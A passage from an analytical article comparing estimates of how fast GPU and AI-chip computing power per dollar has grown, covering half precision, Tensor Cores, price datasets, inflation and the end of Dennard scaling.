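Half-precision speed per dollar improved quickly because manufacturers had only just begun to build GPUs for half-precision arithmetic. They did this mainly by packing two 16-bit numbers into circuits that normally handle one 32-bit number. According to NVIDIA, the Tesla P100 of 2016 does half-precision arithmetic at twice its single-precision speed. AMD (2017) gave the same ratio for its Vega design, with 27.4 TFLOPS at half precision and 13.7 at single.

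Most of Nvidia's consumer cards from the same years could not do this. The GTX 1080 had a peak of 8,228 GFLOPS at single precision but only 128 at half precision, 1/64 as much. In *Half-precision throughput on compute 6.1*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asked whether this low rate was a mistake in the documentation and was told that Nvidia had included half precision only so that programs written for other chips would run. Epoch AI suspected errors in the half-precision speeds of 20 GPUs, which were about 60 times slower than their single-precision speeds, and discarded those figures. Many were probably correct, but including them would not have changed a price-performance frontier, because such a card is never the cheapest for half-precision work.

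Tensor Cores brought a larger improvement. AI Impacts estimated that some GPUs with Tensor Cores lowered the price of half-precision multiply-adds by about half an order of magnitude compared with earlier GPUs. Nvidia's Volta design has 640 Tensor Cores, each doing 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle, for up to 125 TFLOPS.

These jumps are large enough to account for the differences between the three trends. Over the five years from January 2015 to January 2020, the market-price rates imply these gains:

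| Measure of speed | Years per tenfold gain | Gain in five years, orders of magnitude | As a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 17 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| Half precision | 10 | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| Half-precision multiply-add | 4.5 | 1.11 | 12.9 |

Half precision gained 1.6 times as much as single precision, which is less than the doubling from packed arithmetic. The half-precision gain and the Tensor Core jump of half an order of magnitude together make a full order of magnitude in five years, close to the multiply-add result. Apart from these two design changes, computing could have become cheaper at about the same slow pace by all three measures. The single-precision rate comes from a longer period, so the comparison is approximate.

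AI Impacts suspected something similar, writing that half precision might be "catching up" as manufacturers gave it more of the chip, and that this did not necessarily reflect more fundamental progress. Three people, one of them an Nvidia employee, told AI Impacts that transistors used for one kind of arithmetic are not available for another. This constraint applies more to Tensor Cores, which are separate units, than to packed arithmetic, which mostly reuses existing circuits.

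Every GPU in the study that could do fast half-precision computing could also do single-precision computing, so its price covered both. AI Impacts thought half-precision computing could be much cheaper still on a chip that did nothing else.

The multiply-add trend is the most relevant of the three for AI, because neural networks consist mostly of these operations. Our World in Data's *GPU price performance* charts GPUs for AI at 32-bit precision but notes that modern training usually runs at lower, faster precisions. But the multiply-add trend is also the least certain, because its launch-price fit rests on very few points, as Epoch AI later objected. It may also overstate the gain programs achieved. AI Impacts quotes the engineer Grigory Sapunov, who wrote in January 2020 that he knew of nobody who had got such a large speedup from Tensor Cores on real tasks. If programs reached a smaller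 share of peak speed on Tensor Cores than on ordinary units, part of the half-order-of-magnitude jump existed only in the specifications.

Extending the five-year rate assumes that more such jumps will come. At a tenfold gain every five years, computing power per dollar grows 100-fold in a decade. If the Tensor Core jump never repeats and progress returns to the single-precision rate, computing power per dollar grows less than fourfold in the same period. Some further jumps did come when Nvidia added 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a claim of very fast GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, for mixing precisions from 16 bits down to 4 although the shorter formats can do less. Growth from shorter formats is also limited, because the length of a 4-bit number can be halved at most twice more.

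### Gaps in the data

PassMark was effectively the only source of market prices. It seemed to cover just Amazon, Newegg and eBay, and probably only their US sites. AI Impacts did not know whether PassMark collected prices irregularly, or collected them regularly but published only large changes. In the second case, periods of unstable prices would supply more price points than calm periods and so count too heavily, although using only the lowest price from each ten-day period limits this effect.

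As a check, AI Impacts used a dataset from Kaggle, a site where people share data. The dataset has 319,147 prices for 284 GPUs from 2013 to 2018, taken from three price-comparison sites. That is more than eight times as many prices as PassMark has. The dataset is probably *Ethereum Effect Impact On PC Parts Prices* (2018), a university project by a gamer who had noticed the sharp rise in GPU prices and found no good historical data.

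Some of its entries are impossible. They include very cheap FirePro S7150 cards on sale in 2014, two years before AMD released that card. One of the sellers, Club 3D, also appeared with several other implausibly low prices. AI Impacts therefore did not rely on the dataset, but it did calculate the single-precision rates:

| Data | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| PassMark, 2011–2020 | 17 |
| Kaggle, 2013–2018 | 12 |
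| Both combined | 16 |

The FirePro error cannot explain why the Kaggle rate is faster, because a price that is too low near the start of a series makes the later fall look smaller. Prices that are too low near the end would make the fall look larger, and AI Impacts did not clean the data thoroughly enough to tell which kind of error was more common. The shorter period may also contribute to the difference. The Kaggle result is too doubtful to replace the 17-year estimate, but it is another sign that the uncertainty is larger than the published interval.

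PassMark's prices looked like a subset of Kaggle's, which AI Impacts found somewhat reassuring. The overlap makes it unlikely that PassMark misreported shops' asking prices. It is weaker evidence that anyone could buy at those prices, because both datasets may have copied the same faulty offers.

Neither dataset records how many cards were available at each price. The 5% filter is a rough substitute for that information, because it removes prices for being low regardless of how many cards the seller had. If shops sold large numbers of the best-value card, the filter may have removed a genuine bargain.

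The lack of bulk prices is more serious for AI forecasts, since companies that train large models don't buy single cards from Amazon. They may get discounts, but they may also pay far more for datacentre versions. PC Gamer put the price of Nvidia's Tesla V100 at roughly $15,000 in 2018, while the Titan V, which uses the same chip, cost $3,000. This fivefold difference equals about 12 years of progress at the single-precision rate. The study has no data on whether this price ratio stayed constant.

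Many popular GPUs were also missing from the launch-price list because AI Impacts could not find both a price and a speed for them. Such gaps could distort the half-precision results most, since few cards had fast half-precision arithmetic and one missing card could change the frontier for months. AI Impacts thought a better study would start from complete price-comparison data, like the Kaggle dataset, and remove the false entries by a fixed rule.

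## Larger datasets and the rates they give

AI Impacts calculated that single-precision computing per dollar grew tenfold every 12.5 to 17 years. Between 2018 and 2026, other groups compiled their own lists of chips, and all found faster growth, tenfold every five to ten years. The lists contain different chips, and some count Tensor Core operations. These differences, rather than the amount of data, explain much of the disagreement.

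### Median Group's weighted fit

In 2018, Median Group, a research group, collected the prices and single-precision speeds of 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs. It found that FLOPS per dollar doubled every 1.5 years, or grew tenfold every five years. AI Impacts' November 2017 study, also titled *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, had used similar public lists and found that a tenfold gain took 10 to 16 years.

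The group used the usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of FLOPS per dollar, but it weighted each card by the square root of its FLOPS per dollar, so a card with 100 times the FLOPS per dollar of another counted ten times as much. A reader objected that logarithms make such weights unnecessary. Errors in hardware data tend to grow in proportion to the values, so on a logarithmic scale they are about the same size for old and new cards. The group replied that it had used weights because its data did not follow a straight line on that scale. Another suggestion was to fit either a curve that allows for a gradual slowdown or two exponential trends that meet at some date.

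If growth had been steady, the weights would barely affect the estimated rate, because they would raise the whole line towards the best-value cards without changing its slope. But later cards have higher values and therefore larger weights, so if the pace changed, the slope is closer to the later pace. The 1.5-year doubling time mostly describes the last years of the data.

Epoch AI reused these cards for a study in 2022 and found errors in Median Group's estimates, which the group then corrected. Epoch AI does not describe the errors, and its table of earlier work still lists the 1.5 years. It also found no FLOPS figure in the specifications for 14 of the 15 cards released before 2006, so it could not tell where Median Group's speeds for them came from. Those cards had small weights and probably do not explain the fast rate. Still, the five-year figure is the least reliable of the estimates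 from larger lists, because the fit is unusual and the correction is unexplained.

### All GPUs compared with the best ones

Epoch AI merged Median Group's list with a list of 413 GPUs that Sun and colleagues published in 2019. It removed duplicates, near-identical versions and everything older than 2006, which left 470 GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Each has one price, apparently the launch price. An unweighted line fitted to all 470 gives a tenfold gain every 8.2 years (95% interval 7.5 to 9.0). Up to 208 of these GPUs come from Median Group's list, so the two estimates share much of their data even though their rates are so different.

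A reader of Epoch AI's study noted that FLOPS per dollar varied by more than a factor of ten around the trend line, and asked whether a doubling time of "2.46 years" deserved three significant figures. The last digit means little, but the sample is large enough to estimate the rate fairly precisely despite the scatter. If each card is typically half an order of magnitude from the line, and the 470 cards are spread over 16 years, the standard formula for the error of a slope gives a 95% interval of 7.6 to 8.9 years for a tenfold increase, close to the published interval.

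Prices hardly affect this trend. Speed per card doubled every 2.31 years and speed per dollar every 2.46, so the average price of a card rose by about 2% a year. To check whether the cards with known prices were unusual, Epoch AI also fitted a trend to the speeds of 1,848 GPUs, most without a known price, and found almost the same growth. This check covers speed only, so the missing prices could still follow a different trend.

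AI Impacts tracked only the cheapest computing at each date, so its result is easier to compare with Epoch AI's second fit. That fit uses the 57 GPUs with the highest FLOPS per dollar in their month:

| Fit, single precision | Orders of magnitude per year | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all 470 GPUs | 0.122 | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI, best GPU of each month | 0.102 | 9.8 |
| AI Impacts, lowest launch price so far | 0.080 | 12.5 |

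About half of the difference in yearly growth comes from whether all cards or only the best ones are measured. The typical card improved faster than the best one, and the gap between them shrank by a factor of about two over 15 years. Using the 8.2-year figure to predict the lowest available price would count this catching-up as improvement in the best cards.

AI Impacts adjusted for inflation, and its figure of 12.5 years would be almost 14 without the adjustment. Epoch AI doesn't mention adjusting. If it didn't, the remaining gap is slightly larger, and the choice of cards explains about 40% of the difference instead of half.

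Different starting dates may explain much of the remaining difference between the rates. Epoch AI's data begins in 2006 and AI Impacts' trend in November 2007. One reader of Epoch AI's study thought the data before 2008 followed a different pattern, and estimated by eye that the doubling time since then was more than four years, or over 13 years per tenfold gain. AI Impacts had left a similar steep fall in the price of computing out of its trend because it had too little data from those years.

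By a rough calculation, a jump of about a factor of three in the best price-performance during 2006 and 2007 would reconcile the two frontiers. At 0.102 orders of magnitude a year, the best price-performance rises by 1.63 orders of magnitude between the start of 2006 and the end of 2021. Growth at AI Impacts' rate over the last 14 of those years accounts for 1.12, which leaves about half an order of magnitude for the first two.

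Such a jump is possible because GPUs were changing from pure graphics chips into general processors at that time, but the evidence for it is poor. According to Epoch AI, one Nvidia card from 2006 had no FLOPS figure in its specifications, while the GeForce 8800 GTX from the same year did. The first two years strongly affect the rate, even though the speeds of GPUs from those years are the least well documented.

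Epoch AI also fitted a line through 26 GPUs that researchers had used to train well-known AI models. Their FLOPS per dollar grew tenfold every 6.9 years, but the rate for all GPUs falls well within the uncertainty interval of 5.1 to 10.4 years. Epoch AI suspected that AI laboratories had started buying better cards as their budgets grew, which would make the trend look faster without any change in the hardware on sale.

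Researchers often chose cards that did not have the most FLOPS per dollar. A reader of Epoch AI's study explained this by comparing two Nvidia cards, the 3080 and the 3090, which are almost equally fast. The 3090 has 24 gigabytes of memory while the 3080 has only 10, and many AI models do not fit on the 3080 without a lot of extra engineering.

### The figure of 14.7 years

Epoch AI described its trend as considerably faster than most earlier work had found. But its 14.7 years for AI Impacts' 2020 study appears nowhere in AI Impacts' results. The figure is close to the average of 12.5 and 17 years, but it probably comes from using the yearly fall in price as a growth rate:

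| Measure of speed | Yearly fall in launch price | Epoch AI's entry, years per tenfold gain | Correct conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 17% | 14.7 | 12.4 |
| Half precision | 26% | 10.0 | 7.6 |
| Half-precision multiply-add | 46% | 6.1 | 3.7 |

The error makes AI Impacts look more pessimistic at every precision. It exaggerates the disagreement between the two studies for single precision and accounts for nearly all of the apparent disagreement for half precision. Using the 91 GPUs for which it had both a price and a half-precision speed, Epoch AI found a tenfold gain in computing power per dollar every 7.6 years (5.6 to 12.0), the same as the corrected figure for launch prices. The exact match is partly luck, given how wide the interval is.

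Epoch AI instead compared its half-precision result with AI Impacts' rate for multiply-adds, which it criticised for resting on nine data points. The criticism is fair, but the two rates probably measure different things, because AI Impacts' multiply-add series includes Tensor Cores and Epoch AI's half-precision speeds probably do not. If so, Epoch AI's slower rate is not evidence against AI Impacts' faster one.

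The mix of cards also affects Epoch AI's half-precision trend. The speed of the 91 GPUs grew tenfold every 9.7 years, but their speed per dollar grew tenfold every 7.6 years, so their average price must have fallen by about 6% a year. In the full list, prices rose slightly. Fast half-precision arithmetic probably appeared first on expensive cards and later on cheaper ones. If so, about a fifth of the trend comes from the shift to cheaper cards.

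One co-author later commented that Epoch AI's study might have misled readers. He wrote that single precision was the wrong measure for modern AI because it leaves out Tensor Cores and shorter number formats. He now thought effective computing power was probably growing faster than Moore's law.

### Nvidia's datacentre GPUs

Del Sozzo and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, included Tensor Cores in their measure of speed. Their list contains 102 datacentre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, and no gaming cards. They argue that datacentre GPUs do most of the world's AI computing, and that a list combining them with gaming cards gives too much weight to hardware that AI developers seldom use.

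For each chip, they take the highest speed it can reach at a given precision, whichever units do the work. They reason that ordinary units and Tensor Cores compete for the same chip area. The half-precision series therefore switches to Tensor Cores in 2017. It uses the single-precision speed for chips from before 2016, which had no 16-bit arithmetic.

The single-precision series switches to Tensor Cores in 2020, when Nvidia introduced a format called TF32. Del Sozzo and colleagues count TF32 as single precision. It covers the same range of magnitudes as standard single precision, but it keeps only ten bits for a number's digits, as many as half precision. From 2020 on, their series therefore measures less precise arithmetic than AI Impacts did.

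| Quantity per dollar | Growth a year | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half-precision speed | 40.8% | 6.7 |
| Single-precision speed, including TF32 | 31.3% | 8.5 |
| Memory size | 9.0% | 27 |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 31 |

These rates are not adjusted for inflation. With inflation of 2.5% a year, the first two would become tenfold gains every 6.3 and 7.8 years. The rates also leave out sparsity, a feature that doubles a Tensor Core's peak speed if at least two of every four numbers are zero. For programs that can use it, tenfold gains would have come every 5.7 and 6.9 years.

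Two chips are enough to show how strongly the rate depends on Tensor Cores. The lowest speed per dollar among the top GPUs of each year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data is 0.231 GFLOPS. This fits the Tesla C870 of 2007 at a price of about $1,500, or $4.33 per GFLOPS. The H100 came out 15 years later, and Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid $30,000 for one in 2023:

| Speed counted for the H100 | TFLOPS | Price per GFLOPS | Years per tenfold gain since the C870 |
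|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision, ordinary units | 67 | $0.45 | 15 |
| TF32, Tensor Cores | 495 | $0.06 | 8 |
| Half precision, Tensor Cores | 989 | $0.03 | 7 |

The last two results are close to the rates from the whole list. The first is between AI Impacts' 12.5 and 17 years, although it comes from datacentre chips at datacentre prices. A comparison of two chips is only approximate, but it suggests Del Sozzo and colleagues' faster rates come mostly from counting Tensor Cores.

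Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can move to or from its memory each second, improved much more slowly. In 2007 the C870 could do about 4.5 operations for every byte it fetched, while the B300 of 2025 can do about 290 at half precision. For programs that spend most of their time waiting for data, price-performance grew at a rate of tenfold in about 31 years, slower than any rate AI Impacts reported for FLOPS.

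Nvidia tried to relieve this shortage in 2016 with High Bandwidth Memory, stacks of memory chips with a very wide connection to the processor. In the GPUs that have it, bandwidth grew by 26.8% a year. These GPUs also cost more, so the new memory hardly improved bandwidth per dollar.

The half-precision speed of each year's fastest chips rose by 68.7% a year. Their prices rose too, so speed per dollar grew by 37.5% a year, or tenfold every 7.2 years.

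### Other estimates and their price data

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare their rates with two later studies by Epoch AI, from 2023 and 2024, which cover about 170 devices from several makers and treat Tensor Cores separately:

| Growth a year | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision, per chip | 62% | 36% |
| Half precision, per dollar | 41% | 30% |
| Single precision, per chip | 51% | 28% |
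| Single precision, per dollar | 31% | 30% |

The two sources give very different figures for speed per chip but nearly the same figure for single precision per dollar, with a tenfold gain taking 8.5 and 8.8 years. This is partly a coincidence, because TF32 gives the datacentre series a large boost, but datacentre prices rose by 14.8% a year, which offset most of its lead.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' review also includes an estimate by Baily and colleagues, who studied the effect of AI on productivity. They used TechPowerUp's database, which covers laptop, desktop and datacentre GPUs, and counted only ordinary single-precision operations. They report that the price per TFLOPS fell by about 24% a year, or tenfold in 8.4 years. They also report that speed grew by 23% a year and prices fell by 1%, which together imply a fall of only 19.5% a year, or tenfold in 10.6 years. Averages of yearly changes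 do not have to combine exactly, but the two-year gap is a reason to treat the 8.4 years as approximate.

All estimates for datacentre chips rely on poor price data. Nvidia usually doesn't announce a retail price for its best chips, and large customers negotiate discounts and custom versions. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs, ranging from $1,300 to $55,000. The trend over time explains only about half of the variation in these prices, compared with about 90% of the variation in half-precision speed.

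In its newest series, Epoch AI tries to estimate what buyers paid when each chip began shipping in large numbers. It uses reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. When a source gives only a range, Epoch takes the geometric mean of the two ends. It lowers the H100's price from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. It keeps a single price for every other chip, so the series misses later discounts on those chips.

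These prices cover the chip or card alone. For a separate chart of leading hardware, Epoch AI divides the cost of an eight-GPU Nvidia DGX server by eight, so the result includes each GPU's share of the cost of the server and the connections between chips.

Analysts also disagree about how to correct for inflation. Epoch AI's chart of servers uses a producer price index for the data industry. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*, which covers GPUs built for machine learning or used to train models with more than a billion parameters, uses consumer prices. Our World in Data's staff debated the choice and decided that consumer prices best reflect what else the same money could have bought. The choice has a modest effect on the rate. An index that rises one percentage point a year faster than the other adds about one point to the yearly growth in price-performance.

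### Chips weighted by spending

In the lists described so far, a chip that hardly anyone bought can count as much as the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues name 16 models from Nvidia's Ampere generation and only four from the two Blackwell generations, although Blackwell chips received far more money. Epoch AI's 2026 series solves this problem with sales estimates for 24 AI chips. For each quarter it calculates:

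performance per dollar = total speed of all chips sold / total amount spent on them

Epoch AI measures speed in bit-operations per second, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. US export rules use the same unit under the name Total Processing Performance. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts half as much, so the total stays the same.

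Measuring in bit-operations removes most of the apparent progress that comes from shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe a 2024 Nvidia presentation that claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years. The presentation compared the P100's 19 TFLOPS at 16 bits with the B200's 20,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits, and the B200 figure included sparsity. Without sparsity, bit-operations rose from 304 trillion to 40,000 trillion, a factor of 132.

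The series grew by 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in unadjusted dollars, but the rate varied widely. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more computing power per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

Epoch AI's quarterly data explains the slow start. In the second quarter of 2024, 70% of spending still went to the H100 and the closely related H200, whose performance per dollar had improved only through a lower price and general inflation. Nvidia also sold the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market that had about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. By the end of 2025, almost 80% of spending went to two Blackwell products, the GB200 and the GB300, which offered 1.76 and 2.33 times the performance per dollar, respectively, of an H100 at its 2025 price.

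The GB300's value depends on how an analyst counts its 4-bit speed. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the GB300's GPU, the B300, reaches 4,500 TFLOPS at 8 bits and 14,000 at 4 bits. Multiplying speed by bit width gives 36,000 trillion bit-operations a second at 8 bits and 56,000 trillion at 4 bits. The export rules use the higher number. Epoch AI seems to use it too, because it puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the P100's performance, or about 61,000 trillion.

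Refitting Epoch AI's quarterly figures with the GB300 at its 8-bit value lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year and lengthens the time for a tenfold gain from 5.8 to 6.9 years. The slower rate is better for a buyer whose programs need at least 8 bits. The unit therefore does not fully prevent shorter number formats from raising the measured growth rate.

The prices of Google's and Amazon's chips are another weak point. Both companies design chips mainly for their own datacentres, so until recently the chips had no market price. Epoch AI instead uses an estimate of the procurement cost, which covers parts, manufacturing and the manufacturing partner's profit. Nvidia's prices also include Nvidia's own large profit. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.88 times the H100's performance per dollar and two and a half times the GB300's. If Google sold the TPU for two and a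 half times its cost, its advantage over the GB300 would disappear.

This problem affects the level of the series much more than its growth. A fit to the main Nvidia chips alone gives growth of about 48% a year, almost the same as the full series. Nvidia's share of spending was so large that the cheaper chips from Google and Amazon had little effect on the trend.

Three years is a short period for a market that moves in generations. Epoch AI also provides a longer comparison, in which the GB300 offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100, nine years after the P100's launch. That is a tenfold gain every 5.7 years, which seems to confirm the short series. But the progress was concentrated at the beginning:

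| Nvidia chips compared | Years between them | Gain in performance per dollar | Years per tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) to A100 (2020) | 4 | 10-fold | 4 |
| A100 (2020) to GB300 (2025) | 5 | 3.6-fold | 9 |
| A100 to GB300, without the 4-bit speed | 5 | 2.3-fold | 14 |

After Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, between the P100 and the A100, performance per dollar grew much more slowly from chip to chip than the 49% a year in the sales data. The H100 was only about a quarter better per dollar than the A100 at its 2023 price. The sales series starts when buyers were moving to the H100 and ends when most had moved to Blackwell, so it includes the large improvement from Blackwell but misses much of the slower period before it.

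### The estimates side by side

The table below lists the estimates for graphics cards and AI chips. Those that use only ordinary single-precision operations and follow the best-value hardware run from 9.8 to 17 years. The only estimates below six years are Median Group's and those that count Tensor Core operations.

| Study | Hardware | Period | Precision | Price | Fit | Years per tenfold gain |
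|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | graphics cards, Xeon Phi | about 2007–2017 | single | launch | best value, by eye | 10–16 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | graphics cards | 2011–2017 | PassMark 3D score | market | 95th percentile of value list | 12 |
| Median Group, 2018 | 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs | to 2018 | single | one per card | all, weighted | 5.0 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs | 2007–2020 | single | launch | lowest price | 12.5 |
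| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs | 2011–2020 | single | market | lowest price after 5% filter | 17 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs | 2014–2020 | half | launch | lowest price | 8 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs | 2015–2020 | half | market | lowest price after 5% filter | 10 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs | 2014–2020 | half, multiply-add with Tensor Cores | launch | lowest price | 4 |
| AI Impacts, 2020 | GPUs | 2015–2020 | half, multiply-add with Tensor Cores | market | lowest price after 5% filter | 4.5 |
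| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | single | apparently launch | all | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 of the 470 | 2006–2021 | single | apparently launch | best of each month | 9.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used for AI | 2006–2021 | single | apparently launch | all | 6.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 91 GPUs | to 2021 | half | apparently launch | all | 7.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2024 | about 170 AI devices | — | single | — | all | 8.8 |
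| Baily and colleagues | GPUs of all classes | — | single | TechPowerUp's list | average yearly fall | 8.4 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia datacentre GPUs | 2007–2025 | single, then TF32 with Tensor Cores | launch, unadjusted | all | 8.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 68 Nvidia datacentre GPUs | 2007–2025 | half, with Tensor Cores from 2017 | launch, unadjusted | all | 6.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips | 2023–2025 | bit-operations | estimated purchase price or procurement cost | average weighted by spending | 5.8 |

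## Whether the slowdown was real

AI Impacts (2017) concluded that progress in computing power per dollar had slowed. In the quarter-century before 2017, computing power per dollar grew tenfold about every four years, but on recent graphics cards a tenfold gain took ten years or more. There is reasonable evidence for both rates, but the conclusion follows only if they measure the same thing and four years is the right rate for the past.

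### The choice of past rate

At the end of its 2017 study, AI Impacts compares its results with two past rates: a tenfold gain every four years over the last 25 years, and every eight years over the last 75. The eight years is probably a rounded version of Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7-year rate for FLOPS. Only the four-year rate appears in the study's summary and in Grace's blog post, and it makes the slowdown look much larger:

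| Recent estimate, single precision or PassMark score | Years per tenfold gain | As a multiple of 4 years | As a multiple of 7.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2020, market prices | 17 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| AI Impacts 2017, PassMark | 12 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, best GPU of each month | 9.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, all GPUs | 8.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Epoch AI's rate for all GPUs is within the uncertainty interval of the 7.7-year rate, so this comparison shows no clear slowdown for the typical GPU.

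The 7.7-year rate uses the same unit as the GPU data, but it averages about sixty years, including the slow 1960s and 1970s. A slowdown normally means a drop from the pace just before it. Sandberg and Bostrom's MIPS data allow a guess at the recent pace for FLOPS. In the MIPS data, a tenfold gain took 5.6 years overall and 3.5 years in the latest part. If FLOPS sped up in the same proportion, the recent FLOPS rate was 7.7 × 3.5 / 5.6 = 4.8 years per tenfold gain.

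The two rates should also cover the same range of products. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted their lines through all the computers on the list, so the best match is Epoch AI's rate for all GPUs, a tenfold gain every 8.2 years, rather than a rate for the cheapest ones. On this comparison, a tenfold gain took 1.7 times as long as before. Over ten years, the earlier rate gives a 120-fold gain and the later rate gives a 17-fold gain. Grace's figures of four and twelve years imply gains of 320-fold and sevenfold. This slowdown is much smaller than the one AI Impacts reported.

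### Changes of unit and hardware

The older records mostly rate general-purpose computers in MIPS or by benchmark scores, while most of the newer ones use the peak FLOPS of GPUs. AI Impacts acknowledged that this change in measures might explain the different rates, though Grace thought it probably did not and gave no reason.

As far as the unit is concerned, she was probably right. AI Impacts' PassMark series uses measured scores, and it shows about the same pace as the series based on peak FLOPS. Data on CPUs also support her. The economist Kenneth Flamm tracked the scores of Intel's desktop processors on the SPEC benchmarks, which time sets of real programs. Some of these programs, such as file compression, use mainly whole numbers, and others, such as physics simulations, use mainly floating-point numbers. Flamm (2020), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reports these yearly gains in speed per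 chip:

| Period | Whole-number programs | Floating-point programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 34% |
| 2005–2016 | 17% | 25% |

Floating-point programs sped up at least as much as the others in every period. Switching from a measure like MIPS to one like FLOPS should therefore have made recent progress look faster, if it had any effect.

The change of hardware is a more serious objection. Suppose that CPUs and GPUs both improve tenfold every twelve years, and that GPUs always offer ten times as much computing per dollar as CPUs. A buyer who moves from CPUs to GPUs during a twelve-year period gets 100 times as much computing per dollar by the end of it, an average rate of tenfold every six years. A line fitted through CPUs alone or GPUs alone shows a tenfold gain every twelve years. The long-run records include several such moves, for example from mechanical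 calculators to electronic computers and later to microprocessors. The GPU series include none, so they leave out a source of progress that the older rates include.

AI Impacts' own prices suggest how large this effect was. In 2017, a GFLOPS cost $0.71 on a CPU and $0.03 to $0.30 on a GPU, so CPUs were 2.4 to 24 times as expensive. If the gap was similar in 2007 and GPUs' computing power per dollar then grew tenfold every twelve years, a buyer who switched from CPUs to GPUs over the next decade would have ended up with 16 to 160 times as much computing power per dollar. That is a tenfold gain every 4.5 to 8.3 years, and the fast end is close to the old pace. However, the switch helped only people whose programs could run on GPUs, and they could make it only once.

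### The end of Dennard scaling

Flamm's figures for Intel's processors show a slowdown that cannot come from a change of unit or hardware, because they cover one kind of chip and use one measure throughout. The main cause of this slowdown is well understood.

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who also invented the standard type of computer memory. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to its electrical capacitance, times the square of its voltage, times the number of times it switches per second. Each new generation of chips made transistors about 30% shorter. Capacitance and voltage fell by the same 30%, and the clock could run about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). Power per transistor therefore changed by a factor of

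0.7 × 0.7² × 1/0.7 = 0.49

Each transistor used half the power and took up half the area, so a square millimetre of chip produced no more heat than before.

This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays constant, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1/0.7 = 1. Each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. Flamm dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2003–2004, when cooling faster chips became too expensive. Intel had sold no chip faster than 4 GHz until shortly before he wrote.

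Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. If 90% of a program can run in parallel, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. The work in graphics and neural networks is much easier to divide, which is one reason GPUs pulled ahead of CPUs.

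An idealised calculation shows how much rising clock speeds had contributed. Assume that a square millimetre of silicon always costs the same, that each generation doubles the number of transistors on it, and that speed is proportional to the number of transistors times the clock speed. Computing per dollar then grows tenfold in this many years:

| Time between generations | Clock 1.4 times as fast each generation | Constant clock |
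|---|---|---|
| 3 years, usual until the mid-1990s | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 2 years, usual from the mid-1990s to 2014 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 years | 11.0 | 16.6 |

With a new generation every two years and rising clock speeds, the calculation gives almost the same pace as the older records, a tenfold gain every four years. Without the rise in clock speeds, a tenfold gain takes 6.6 years.

The five-year row matters because new generations also began to arrive late. Flamm writes that Nvidia and AMD launched graphics chips with 28-nanometre technology in 2011 and skipped the next generation, which did not make transistors cheaper for them. They did not adopt a newer technology until 2016. This delay spans most of the period covered by AI Impacts' PassMark data, and it is direct evidence that slow progress in GPUs had a technical cause. The close match between 16.6 years and AI Impacts' slowest rates is partly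 luck, because the calculation leaves out better chip designs, changes in profit margins and the rising cost of processing silicon.

Figures on manufacturing costs are less clear. In 2012, Intel told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 30% a year until 2007 and by 18% a year since then. In its 2015 figures, the cost fell by only 12% to 18% a year for the older generations and faster for the newest one. Flamm thinks Intel had probably changed its definition of transistor density. The 2015 figures suggest that the decline in costs was not slowing, but Intel's next generation then arrived about two years later than planned. Taking that delay into account, Flamm calculates that costs fell by just 9.7% a year, a rate at which a tenfold fall takes more than twenty years.

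### The dispute over microprocessor prices

Computing power per dollar can keep growing even when chip speeds grow slowly, as long as chip prices fall. Economists disagree about whether prices fell for microprocessors, the CPUs of ordinary computers.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index for microprocessors fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013. Prices fall tenfold in 3.5 years at the first rate and in 37 years at the second. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that most of this slowdown came from the way the Bureau calculated the index.

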